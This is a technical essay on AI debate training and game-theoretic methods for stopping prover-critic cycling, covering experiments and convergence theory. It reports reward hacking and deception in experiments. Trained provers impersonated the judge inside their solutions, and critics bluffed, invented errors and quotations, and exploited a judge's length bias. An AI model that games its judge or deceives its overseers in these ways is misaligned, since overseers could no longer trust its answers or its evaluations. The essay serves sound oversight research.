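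This critic often nitpicked. Honesty would cycle only if lies won more often than honest answers against a nitpicking critic, and another experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that they didn't. When the researchers instructed the prover to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, and accuracy climbed to about the same peak as before. With a weaker judge, they also instructed the critic to mislead. It bluffed and invented arithmetic errors, and the judge often believed it, but the prover's accuracy still rose about as much as it had with an ordinary critic.

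Correct answers must therefore have earned more than wrong ones overall, even against a dishonest critic. This is the condition under which the nitpicking game settles on an honest prover and a nitpicking critic, and Kenton and colleagues' players ended up close to that outcome. The plateau may reflect these payoffs more than any general tendency of debate training to converge.

However, the researchers call this a mild test. The instructed lies were clumsy at first, with answers that didn't follow from the prover's working. In one case the prover wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. A prover that learned to lie through training would probably lie more convincingly.

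The prover that trained without a critic discovered some effective tricks, including inserting remarks into its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. These remarks appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The prover that trained with a critic didn't develop this habit, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Such tricks would probably start to work again if a critic lost the ability to expose them.

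The critic might also be slow to recover that ability. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the prover and rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critic's reward rose only slowly. The same model could learn to classify solutions as right or wrong when they rewarded it for that directly, so the main difficulty was convincing the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change. In the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, such a long delay would give a lying prover more time to win.

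The researchers also repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. A habit of fooling the judge seemed to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. They think this may be because the judge makes similar mistakes on all problems, while each problem needs somewhat different mathematics. If so, a prover that returned to lying might do it on many kinds of question at once, and a developer would be more likely to notice the fall in its overall accuracy.

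### When the critic takes over

This stability depended on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long answers. Kenton and colleagues report in a blog post about the work that the prover's accuracy collapsed. They prevented this by penalizing critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They expect debate training to end in judge hacking unless the developer restricts the players in some similar way.

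When a critic beats every answer, training collapses rather than cycles. The prover earns almost nothing whatever it does, so the reward gives it little incentive either to be honest or to lie. A cycle would require the prover to find a new strategy that beats the critic.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment in which the critic partly achieved such a takeover. The prover and critic were both copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Chinese open-weight model, and worked on the harder problems from a standard mathematics benchmark. The main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In one version of the game, the prover gave a solution and the critic replied. In a longer version, the prover could answer the critique, but the critic still spoke last.

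The prover's accuracy rose throughout training. With the weaker judge, its final accuracy was between that of a prover trained without a critic and one trained on the correct answers. But after about 50 steps of the longer game, the judge's verdicts became much less reliable, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer game, it first agreed with the prover, then declared the solution wrong in its last turn, when the prover could no longer reply. This also misled a stronger judge, but more slowly.

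Accuracy rose even while the judge was rejecting correct answers, probably because the training method compared eight attempts at the same question and reinforced those that did better than average. Even if the judge rejected most attempts, the prover could learn from the differences among them. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit, the critic may have won so completely that too few differences remained for the prover to learn from.

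The published curves come from a single random seed and show drift in one direction. Training puts little pressure on a critic to stay good at finding real errors if it can win without finding them, so a longer run might have reached a stage at which lying was rewarded, though the curves show no sign of this. Kenton and colleagues say the model could already solve most of these problems before training, and think this is why the experimenters limited how much it could write. The model's rising accuracy may therefore partly reflect learning to work within that limit.

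Kenton and colleagues saw a similar drift when they weakened their judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffing, sometimes with invented quotations from the prover's solution, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate as training continued. Adding a rebuttal from the prover slowed the decline, although the rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations. Even so, the prover's first answers were more accurate with the rebuttal round than without it.

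Google DeepMind's researchers accept a dishonest critic if it makes the prover's first answer more honest, because a developer would keep only that answer after training and discard the rest of the debate. But the critic's conduct matters a great deal for cycling, because the critic determines which of the prover's future lies will succeed. A developer who tracked only the prover's accuracy could miss when the critic stopped being able to catch those lies.

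### Does the critic need to learn?

If a fixed critic worked as well as a trained one, developers could avoid the two-player problem by training only the prover. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a group that does empirical research on debate, tested how much a better critic helps, without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every pair.

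They then imitated training by selection. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a player draws $n$ of its candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If $N$ candidates stand in order from the worst, rank 1, to the best, rank $N$, the one at rank $r$ is chosen with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n .$$

With 50 candidates, the best one has a 2% chance of being selected when $n = 1$ and about an 18% chance when $n = 10$. The researchers could therefore use a larger $n$ to simulate more training, and set it separately for each player without generating anything new.

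On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the prover's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic, without selecting among its attacks, removed this effect. Also selecting the critic's best attacks made no clear difference to accuracy, on these problems or on the logic puzzles and formal proofs the researchers also tested. Their main sample had only 28 questions, so they couldn't rule out a small benefit.

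This method cannot reveal a cycle because neither player adapts a second time. The critic selects its attack after seeing the solution, and the prover then selects the solution that does best against those attacks. The prover therefore leads and the critic follows, and this order already removes the usual cycle of each player adapting to the other.

The method also leaves out another likely source of cycling. On a single question, a critic that can see the solution doesn't need to randomise, because it can pick the most damaging reply. Honesty is more likely to cycle when a network applies one general habit, such as nitpicking, to many questions at once. Arcadia Alignment selects separately for each question and acknowledges that it can't study habits that generalise.

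Results from training runs favor critics that keep learning. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, debate against a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, also found that critics trained alongside the model were more effective than fixed ones when the model wrote factual text or code. In that system, an outside check determines whether the critic has found a real error, so the critic can't win by nitpicking.

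The two sets of results may not conflict. A fixed critic is part of a fixed reward, and a prover that trains against it for long enough will probably find arguments that the critic handles badly. Choosing the best of ten answers may be too little pressure for that to happen, as Arcadia Alignment suggests. If this is right, developers who freeze the critic to avoid cycling bring back the risk of reward hacking.

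### Fluctuation without learning

A training curve can rise and fall without any change of strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models in prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator gives each part of the prover's argument a probability. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and questions about long passages of text. They updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, as the theory's leader-follower order suggests.

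The estimator's accuracy wavered around 60% with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero. Guan and Hou measured how far the prover had moved from the original model, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the curve was almost perfectly flat. The prover had hardly changed, so it was barely adapting to the estimator and gave the estimator little to adapt to.

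They then ran the debates with learning switched off for both players. The estimator's scores still varied widely from one iteration to the next, somewhat more than they had during training. This is a useful control because variation without learning can't be a cycle between learners. A few scores in the frozen runs looked perfect only because the estimator had failed to give a valid probability.

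Small samples alone could produce such a pattern. If an iteration tested the estimator on 30 claims, the estimator's measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Guan and Hou smooth their curves with a rolling average over five iterations, which would reduce the error to about 4 points. Smoothing also makes noise look more like a cycle, because neighboring points share four of their five measurements and tend to rise and fall together.

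Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and that good incentives at equilibrium don't guarantee that gradient training will reach that equilibrium. The general point is sound, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave an estimate close to 50% every time. Models this weak may be unable to play the game. Guan and Hou also say that the agents converged to degenerate strategies, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed during training.

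The training also departed from the theory in that the estimator learned from truth labels supplied by larger models rather than from the debate's payoffs. Even a successful run would therefore not have shown whether the protocol's own rewards lead to an honest equilibrium. Guan and Hou recommend training the estimator separately until it gives reliable probabilities, and only then letting the two players learn together. That would at least make a later oscillation easier to interpret.

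### Earlier debate runs

Two earlier experiments used a reading task in which the debaters could see a story and the judge couldn't. Both assigned one debater to the right answer and the other to a wrong one, so they could have shown changes in how well the players argued or judged, but not a debater switching from honesty to lying.

Anthropic reported on the first in an update about its work in 2023. The debaters, based on Claude 2, wrote their arguments without seeing each other's, and the judge learned from the correct answers. Judge accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% at the start to 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. A judge that saw no arguments stayed near 67%, so the trained judge was learning to use the debates. Later debaters also had higher Elo ratings. These results don't rule out cycling, because three accuracy measurements can show at most one rise and one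 fall, and ratings can keep rising while strategies cycle.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a fixed judge. They had every checkpoint debate every other and estimated that the average win rate rose from 31% at the start of training to 67% at the end. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when it heard the better debaters. A model trained to persuade the same judge without an opponent produced no such improvement.

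All these checkpoints came from a single pass over a fixed set of stored debates, so the model wasn't adapting to an opponent that adapted back. New debates against an updated model entered the data only once, between the first and second rounds of training. Even a complete table of matches between these checkpoints would therefore be weak evidence about whether strategies cycle under continuous self-play.

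### A reported cycle in self-generated questions

The clearest claim of cycling in a language model comes from a different kind of self-play, in which one model (the challenger) writes questions and another (the solver) answers them. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied an earlier method called R-Zero. R-Zero has no judge to persuade, and the solver learns from its own majority answers. The challenger gets the highest reward for questions on which half of the solver's attempts agree. A penalty discourages it from repeating itself within a batch, but not from reusing questions from earlier rounds.

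Li and colleagues call the result "cross-iteration mode cycling". They had GPT-4o compare each new question with the most similar earlier ones. The share of new questions that repeated an old one in substance rose from 71% to 84% during training. The solver's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 49.1 in the third round to 42.9 in the fifth, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6. A model twice the size fell only from 54.7 to 53.1.

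These measurements show that the challenger repeated itself, but not that it cycled in the stricter sense of dropping one kind of question, moving to others and later returning to the first. A challenger that kept asking the same few kinds of question would also score high on repetition, and R-Zero's challenger did have persistently low entropy, meaning its output varied little. The solver's score also did not recover after it fell. The fall may have had a different cause, since a solver that learns from its own majority answers can reinforce its mistakes.

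Li and colleagues penalized the challenger for questions that resembled any stored from earlier rounds. They compared questions by the steps needed to solve them, so that changing chickens and rabbits into cars and wheels wouldn't count as new. They also mixed old questions into the solver's training. Repetition then fell from 59% to 53%, and the average score was still rising after five rounds, when it reached 52.6.

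They tested solvers from different rounds of the improved method on questions from different challengers. The table shows some of the results, as the percentage of questions each solver answered correctly.

| Questions written by | Untrained solver | Solver 1 | Solver 3 | Solver 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger 1 | 47.5 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 60.5 |
| Challenger 3 | 46.5 | 47.5 | 51.5 | 56.5 |
| Challenger 5 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 43.0 | 50.5 |

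The latest solver did best on the oldest questions, so there is no sign that it lost old skills as it gained new ones. Solver 4 scored higher than solver 5 on questions from challengers 2 and 4, which the table leaves out, but by no more than 1.5 points. Each challenger wrote questions that the solver it trained against could answer about half the time, so that success rate stayed near 50% and did not show the progress on both sides. With 200 questions per set, each score has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

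This table covers only the improved method, but the same test on R-Zero would have been more useful for studying cycles. If R-Zero's later solvers had lost the ability to answer early questions and then regained it when those questions returned, the claim of cycling would be much stronger. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that the amount a model could learn from its own coding tasks varied substantially from one round to the next, but this variation could come from a cycle, noise or a shortage of new tasks.

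### How many runs could have revealed a cycle

A run can reveal a cycle in honesty only if both players keep learning from each other, the prover is free to choose its answer, and accuracy is measured often enough and for long enough. Of the experiments described here, only Kenton and colleagues' debate runs clearly meet these conditions. Accuracy leveled off with about 60% of training left, enough time for any cycle lasting up to 30% of the run to complete twice. A large cycle in that range should have been visible, unless it was fast enough for the smoothing to hide. The experiment with Qwen models could have revealed a fast cycle, but one seed wouldn't have been enough to distinguish it from chance variation.

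These runs offered one good opportunity to observe a cycle in honesty, and no cycle appeared. In that game, correct answers seem to have received higher rewards than wrong ones even when the critic was dishonest. None of the runs tested the harder case, where a well-made lie beats a correct answer that the critic nitpicks, for long enough to see what the players would do.

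## Averaging over training and playing against past opponents

When players circle an equilibrium, their average strategy is often close to it, so the history of a training run can be more useful than its latest checkpoint. Developers can store old opponents and train each new player against them, or they can release a mixture of many checkpoints instead of the last one.

### Fictitious play

The oldest method of this kind is fictitious play, in which each player answers the mixture of its opponent's past moves. George Brown proposed it around 1950 as a way of calculating equilibria. Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ count the moves each player has made in $t$ rounds, and let $A$ be the table of payoffs to the first player. The next moves are

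$$i_t \in \arg\max_i\,(A y_t)_i, \qquad j_t \in \arg\min_j\,(A^\top x_t)_j ,$$

and the averages $x_t/t$ and $y_t/t$ estimate the equilibrium.

Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works through rock-paper-scissors. If the players break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, their average play gets closer to one third of each move, but their current play stays completely predictable for longer and longer. Both play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. After 900 rounds, each has played rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times, which is within about 2 percentage points of one third each. Both then play rock 61 times in a row. After 90,000 rounds, the shares are within a quarter of a percentage point of one third, and the next run of rock lasts 601 rounds.

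*An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951) proves that the averages converge in zero-sum games by showing that the product of $t$ and their duality gap grows more slowly than $t$, so the gap shrinks to zero. The proof divides the game into long stretches of equal length. If some move is never a best reply during a stretch, the players are in effect playing a smaller game without that move, and by induction the product grows only slowly. If every move is a best reply at some point in a stretch, the product at the end of the stretch is at most four times the largest payoff times the length of the stretch, however many rounds came before it.

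Robinson's proof also covers a version in which the players take turns, which seemed to converge faster in numerical examples. Berger writes in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's own process also differed from the modern one in the order in which players update their beliefs.

The guarantee can be very slow to take effect. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Wang disproved this with a ten-move game in which it shrinks only like $t^{-1/3}$. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that for every whole number $k \ge 2$, some game with $(k+1)^2-5$ moves has a gap that shrinks like $t^{-1/k}$. In the 76-move game, where $k = 8$, halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many in rock-paper-scissors.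 These games are contrived, so real training needn't be this slow, but a developer can't rely on any one number of rounds being enough for every game.

The averages may also never settle. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, shows that when a player has a range of equilibrium mixtures that all use every move, its average approaches the range but can't converge to any one mixture. The result assumes that the average starts outside the range, as it does for a player with no prior beliefs. If the mixtures in such a range differed in honesty, the average honesty rate could keep drifting.

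Fictitious play gives a particularly bad last iterate in the nitpicking game. Each new prover is a best reply to the record of past critics, so it either always answers honestly or always lies. In the long run, about 60% of the versions always answer honestly and the rest always lie, so a developer who releases only the last version may release one that always lies.

### Versions for neural networks

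A language model has too many possible answers for its average play to be computed by counting moves. Neural fictitious self-play, which Heinrich and Silver introduced in 2016, instead gives each player two networks. The first learns by reinforcement learning to beat the opponent's average play. The second learns to imitate the first network's moves from all of training, so it approximates the player's own average play. During training, the player mostly uses the second network and sometimes the first. It stores a random sample of all the first network's moves in memory, so early moves are as likely to be kept as late ones. At the end, the developer keeps the imitating network.

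Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, store whole policies instead. Their method, policy-space response oracles or PSRO, starts with one random policy per player and repeats four steps:

1. Play every stored policy of one player against every stored policy of the other, and record the payoffs in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture of stored policies for each player.
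3. Train a new policy for each player against the other's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the store.

The method depends on how the second step weights the policies. If all the weight is on the newest policy, each version learns to beat its predecessor, so in rock-paper-scissors training cycles through the three moves. Equal weights give fictitious play. Choosing weights that form an equilibrium of the payoff table each time gives an older method called double oracle.

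Double oracle solves the nitpicking game in two rounds of additions when the store begins with an honest prover and a hunting critic. The first round adds a nitpicking critic, the best reply to the honest prover. That critic now gets all the weight, so the second round adds a lying prover, the best reply to it. The store then holds both kinds of prover and both kinds of critic, so the equilibrium of the table is the equilibrium of the game, and further training finds nothing better. The lying prover ends up with 40% of the weight.

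Larger games may need many more policies. Lanctot and colleagues note that double oracle converges in two-player games but may have to list every strategy first, as it must in rock-paper-scissors. Each new policy also takes a full reinforcement learning run, and a run that starts from scratch may spend much of its time relearning basic skills. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) adds that such a run may not find a good reply. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) reports that playing the games needed to fill the table uses the most computation. If a store holds 20 provers and 20 critics, adding one of each creates 41 new pairings, or 8,200 debates at 200 debates per pairing.

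The convergence theory for PSRO, like Robinson's theorem, focuses on two-player zero-sum games, and *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) warns that the guarantees don't hold beyond them. These guarantees would cover the debate game of Kenton and colleagues if training found best replies, but not the game of Elasky and colleagues, because both players can win it.

### The AlphaStar league

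AlphaStar had the best-known opponent pool. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) describes a league of twelve learning agents that regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the shared pool.

Three of the twelve were main agents, one for each of the game's races. They played partly against one another's current versions and partly against the pool, where they more often met opponents that tended to beat them. Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses. Six league exploiters trained against the whole pool, to find strategies that nothing in it could counter. The exploiters periodically went back to an initial version trained on human games, so that they would look for new attacks instead of refining old ones.

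The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of human players. Twelve agents each trained on 32 specialised chips for 44 days. Nine of them were sparring partners for the main agents and used three quarters of the hardware.

Smaller experiments separated the effects of the pool and the exploiters. Training only against the current opponent gave an Elo rating of 1519, and mixing in past opponents gave a similar 1540. But the self-play agent's win rate against its most difficult past version averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. Training only against past opponents, chosen uniformly, kept this win rate high but lowered the rating to 1143. Adding both kinds of exploiter to the mixture raised the rating from 1540 to 1824.

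These results suggest that playing old opponents mainly prevents forgetting, while playing current ones drives progress. Besides using the league, AlphaStar's training included a penalty for straying from the play it had learned from humans, which may also have kept training stable. Vinyals and colleagues note that their matches against people didn't measure how exploitable the agents would be if someone played them repeatedly.

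An agent's training opponents also affect which opponents it can beat. Ananda Kumar chose card-game opponents mostly by $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the learner's recent score against that opponent on a scale from 0 to 1. An even opponent gets a weight of 0.25, and one the learner beats 90% of the time gets 0.09. One training recipe required at least 40% of the choices to be fixed outside opponents, such as a rule-based program. Agents trained this way were the hardest for outsiders to beat, but their average rank against the other trained agents was 17.7 out of 20. A critic trained mostly against a fixed collection of liars could do well in tests with planted lies but badly against the prover it actually faces.

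### When a pool doesn't help

In fictitious play, each player makes a full best reply to the opponent's past play in every round. Taking small steps against past opponents instead can make cycling worse. In the game $xy$ with a step size of 0.1, players who respond to each other's current positions drift to about 1.6 times their starting distance from the equilibrium in 100 steps. If each responds to the average of the opponent's last ten positions, they end up more than ten times as far away. This happens because each player reacts to where the other was several steps ago, so it turns back too late and overshoots further. If a pool of past opponents is meant to stop this kind of cycling, each new player therefore has to train long enough to get close to a best reply.

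Old opponents are more directly useful against the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, because lying provers in the pool give the critic practice. In the forgetting game, the critic must face lies in about 10% of its games to stay good enough at hunting for them. Suppose half its games are against randomly chosen past provers, the first ten provers lied half the time, and every prover since has been honest. With 20 provers in the pool, the critic meets lies in 12.5% of its games. With 50, it meets them in only 5%, and its skill starts to decay. As training continues to produce honest provers, they gradually fill the pool, and it stops protecting against the cycle.

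Choosing opponents by difficulty, as AlphaStar did, wouldn't fully solve this. In that game, an honest prover wins 70% of debates against a critic that hunts 90% of the time, and a liar wins 27%, so the critic would mostly practice against honest provers. The rule would begin to favor liars only once the critic was weak enough that lying won more often than honesty. Lanctot and colleagues give every stored policy a minimum probability of being chosen, but if the minimums are equal, the liars' share still shrinks as the pool grows. A fixed quota of old liars would work better, if the developer can tell which provers lied.

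### What it means to average a language model

Drawing a checkpoint at random for each question reproduces the time average exactly if that checkpoint writes the whole answer or plays the whole debate. Suppose one checkpoint always argues that a proof is valid and another always argues that it has a gap. Drawing a new checkpoint for every sentence would produce self-contradictory arguments that neither checkpoint would write.

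Averaging the networks' weights takes fewer computing resources, but it generally produces a different policy. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$, which equals $x$. Swapping the two units doesn't change the output, but averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every $x$.

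Nearby checkpoints from one run rarely differ by such a swap, and averaging their weights often gives a good network. GAN developers routinely average generator weights this way. But the averaged network differs from the mixture of checkpoints. Suppose a network with a single weight $\theta$ is honest with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If one checkpoint is honest 99.9% of the time and another 23%, the mixture is honest about 61% of the time, but the averaged network is honest about 95% of the time. If the two rates were 0.1% and 77%, the mixture would be honest about 39% of the time and the averaged network about 5%.

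Distillation lies between these two methods. The developer samples answers from all the checkpoints and trains one new model to imitate them, much as the second network does in neural fictitious self-play. With enough examples and capacity, the new model would reproduce the mixture. It could also stay consistent within an answer, because it conditions each word on what it has already written.

| Method | Does it play the mixture? | Extra training | Serving |
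|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a checkpoint per question | Yes | None | Every checkpoint must be available |
| Distil the checkpoints | Approximately | Sampling from all of them, plus one training run | One model |
| Average the weights | Not in general | None | One model |

Storing the checkpoints is practical. A model with 30 billion parameters takes about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100 full copies need about 6 terabytes. If training changes only a small adapter on a shared base model, the copies can be thousands of times smaller. Only one checkpoint has to run for each question, though switching between full-sized models takes time.

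Ananda Kumar found that a student distilled from six teachers was weaker than its best teacher. After further self-play, students distilled from six checkpoints of one algorithm beat students distilled from more varied teachers, which is encouraging for distilling a single run. But each teacher trained a separate part of the student, so the experiment didn't directly test imitating a mixture.

### The average still lies

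In the nitpicking game, a perfect mixture of the prover's checkpoints lies on 40% of questions, the same rate as at the game's equilibrium. Averaging removes the swings in honesty but doesn't make the prover more honest overall.

That is still useful for some purposes. In the earlier example, where a cycling checker examines each paper five times, drawing a new checkpoint for each check would cut a bad paper's chance of passing from about 30% to about 3%, because the checks would no longer all come from the same phase of the cycle.

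But a developer who could measure honesty would do better to release the checkpoint that is honest 90% of the time. A nitpicking critic could exploit it during training, but users have no reason to care how often it would lose debates. Averaging makes more sense when nobody can tell which checkpoints are honest.

In games that do reward honesty, a uniform average has a different drawback, because it includes checkpoints from before the prover learned to be honest. If the prover always lied during the first fifth of training and always answered honestly afterward, the average would lie 20% of the time, whereas the final checkpoint would never lie. Leaving out the early checkpoints fixes this, but the developer has to decide how many to leave out.

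### Uses in oversight games

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, ask how debaters could achieve low regret when a move can be any text of a given length. Messages of $n$ bits give $N = 2^n$ possible moves, too many to keep a score for each, so they assume an oracle that finds the best reply to the opponent's past play in a single step.

Even with an exact best-reply oracle, the computation needed for low regret grows with $\sqrt{N}$ in the worst case, which is $2^{500}$ for a 1,000-bit message. With a "smooth" oracle, which adds random noise to the value of each reply before choosing, total regret after $T$ rounds is on the order of $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. If both debaters in a zero-sum game use a smooth oracle, their average play approaches equilibrium.

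With 1,000-bit messages, $\ln N$ is about 693. Ignoring constants, the debaters would need around 277,000 rounds to reduce average regret to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round calls the oracle once, and for a language model, finding a best reply to the whole history might take an entire training run. The theorem shows that the number of possible messages isn't in itself the obstacle, but it assumes an oracle that does the hard part of training.

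Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this convergence, because they trained no models. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 reading questions. In three variants, the researchers added noise to the scores the debaters saw from the judge, let the debaters sample their replies randomly, or did both. The judge chose the right answer more often in all three variants than with neither change. The improvement with both changes was barely significant ($p = 0.045$, one-sided), which is weak evidence given that there were three variants.

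*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (February 2026) trains a verifier against past opponents as well as current ones. In its game, a fixed solver answers mathematics problems. A faithful translator rewrites the solutions to be easy to check, while a sneaky translator writes convincing proofs of wrong answers. Each round, the translators and the verifier restart from their base models. The translators train against the latest verifier, and a new verifier then trains on proofs from all the translators so far, with the weight on round $i$ proportional to $2^i$.

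Because the verifier restarts and learns everything again from the stored proofs, it can't lose a defense it learned in an earlier round. The method also takes little compute, since the verifier reads finished text and the old translators don't have to run again. A critic that comments once on a finished answer could train in the same way, but a debate with several turns would need the old prover to reply.

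The latest round always makes up at least half of the verifier's training data, and after many rounds, proofs from five rounds earlier make up only about 1.6%. Fictitious play's guarantee doesn't cover weights that favor recent rounds this heavily. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the latest move always counts for at least half of the record, the record can never settle at one third for each move.

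The published curves cover two rounds, too few to reveal a cycle. The sneaky translator took longer to find convincing false proofs in the second round, which suggests a stronger verifier. The faithful translator scored 56.9% on test problems, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while a prover trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3%. Because the solver is fixed, the answers can't cycle between true and false while the translator stays faithful, though the quality of the proofs still can. This protection depends on training the solver and verifier with known answers.

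*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does safety training with one model as both attacker and defender, and replays past failures so that the model doesn't forget how to handle them.

### Whether training needs a population

Vinyals and colleagues write that ordinary self-play can chase cycles "indefinitely without making progress". The theorems show that certain ways of using history lead to equilibrium in zero-sum games, but they don't show that other methods fail, so they don't imply that all competitive training needs a population of opponents.

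AlphaZero, which trained only against its latest network, is the clearest counterexample to the need for past opponents. The AlphaStar experiments gave more mixed results. Without past opponents, the agent's rating was almost as high, but it was much more likely to lose to some earlier version of itself. The rating may be what matters for a board-game program, but those losses matter more in an oversight game, because a critic that can no longer beat an earlier prover could be fooled by that prover's lies.

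Kenton and colleagues' debate runs can't show whether playing against past opponents prevents cycling in language models. Honesty seems to have been the better strategy in that game whatever the critic did, so a pool of past opponents would have had little cycling to prevent. Nobody has published a proper test, which would compare several runs that use past opponents with several that don't, in a game where lying is sometimes the better strategy.

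Training against a population of past opponents is not enough either. In Tseng and colleagues' experiment, KataGo kept training on games from every earlier round of attacks, yet a new adversary could still beat it when KataGo used little search. Stored opponents protect a player only against strategies that at least one of them already uses.

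## Methods that make the final policy settle

Averaging leaves a developer with a mixture of many checkpoints. Other methods change the update rule so that the players spiral into an equilibrium and the developer can keep the last policy. A lower learning rate, which Kenton and colleagues used, only slows the cycle in the game $xy$. To converge, the players need a better prediction of the opponent's next policy, or something that pulls them toward the equilibrium.

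### Looking one step ahead

In the extragradient method, both players take a trial step, return to where they were, and then take the real step using the gradients they found at the trial point. In the game $xy$ the trial point is

$$\hat x = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad \hat y = y_t + \eta x_t ,$$

and the real step is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta \hat y, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta \hat x .$$

Suppose the players are at $x=1$, $y=0$. An ordinary simultaneous step takes them to $(1,\eta)$, slightly outside the circle they started on. There $y$ is positive, which gives the first player a reason to lower $x$, so the real step ends at $(1-\eta^2,\eta)$, slightly inside the circle. Each step multiplies $x^2+y^2$ by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is below 1 for any step size below 1. With $\eta=0.1$, the players are at 61% of their starting distance after 100 steps and 0.7% after 1,000, whereas ordinary steps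 would have carried them outward.

The trial step doubles the cost, because in a debate the developer would have to run a second batch of debates with the trial policies. Optimistic gradient steps avoid this by reusing the previous gradient:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 2\eta y_t + \eta y_{t-1}, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 2\eta x_t - \eta x_{t-1} .$$

Each player updates with the current gradient plus its change since the last step, in effect guessing that the trend will continue. With a step size of $\eta=0.1$, the players' distance from equilibrium falls to about 0.6% of its starting value after 1,000 steps.

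*On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games* (Feng, Fu and colleagues, 2023) lists proofs that both methods converge in the last iterate. The proofs cover games with payoffs like $xy$, where the players can choose any real numbers, and zero-sum games where they choose probabilities. Some also cover games in which each player's loss is convex in its own choice. All of them assume that the payoffs don't change during training.

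That assumption matters more for optimistic steps. Suppose the payment alternates between $xy$ and $-xy$ from round to round. The equilibrium is still $x=y=0$. With $\eta=0.1$, extragradient steps bring the players about 1% closer to it every two rounds, while ordinary gradient steps take them about 1% farther away and optimistic steps about 3% farther away. Optimistic steps fail because they rely on the previous gradient, which came from a different game. Extragradient takes both of its gradients in the current game. Feng and colleagues prove that extragradient converges in every game that changes periodically in this way, and that optimistic steps can diverge exponentially. *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games* (2024) shows the same difference for constrained strategies such as probabilities.

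The difference is smaller if the payoffs settle. Feng and colleagues show that both methods converge if the remaining changes in the payoffs add up to a finite total. A judge that learns quickly at first and then almost stops might meet this condition, but one that keeps adapting to the players wouldn't.

### Pulling the policy toward a reference

Friction can also stop the circling, as the gradient penalty did in the Dirac-GAN. For policies, the usual friction is a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning...*, studied a method of this kind called magnetic mirror descent. Let $q_t(a)$ be the payoff of action $a$ against the current opponent, $\rho$ the reference, which they call the magnet, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The next policy is the one that maximises

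$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,[q_t(a)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t) .$$

The last term keeps each step small. The middle term, with strength $\alpha$ (also called the temperature), does the damping. In logarithms, the solution is

$$\log \pi_{t+1}(a) = \frac{\log \pi_t(a) + \eta\, q_t(a) + \alpha\eta \log \rho(a)}{1+\alpha\eta} + c ,$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is multiplicative weights with a slight pull toward $\rho$ at every step.

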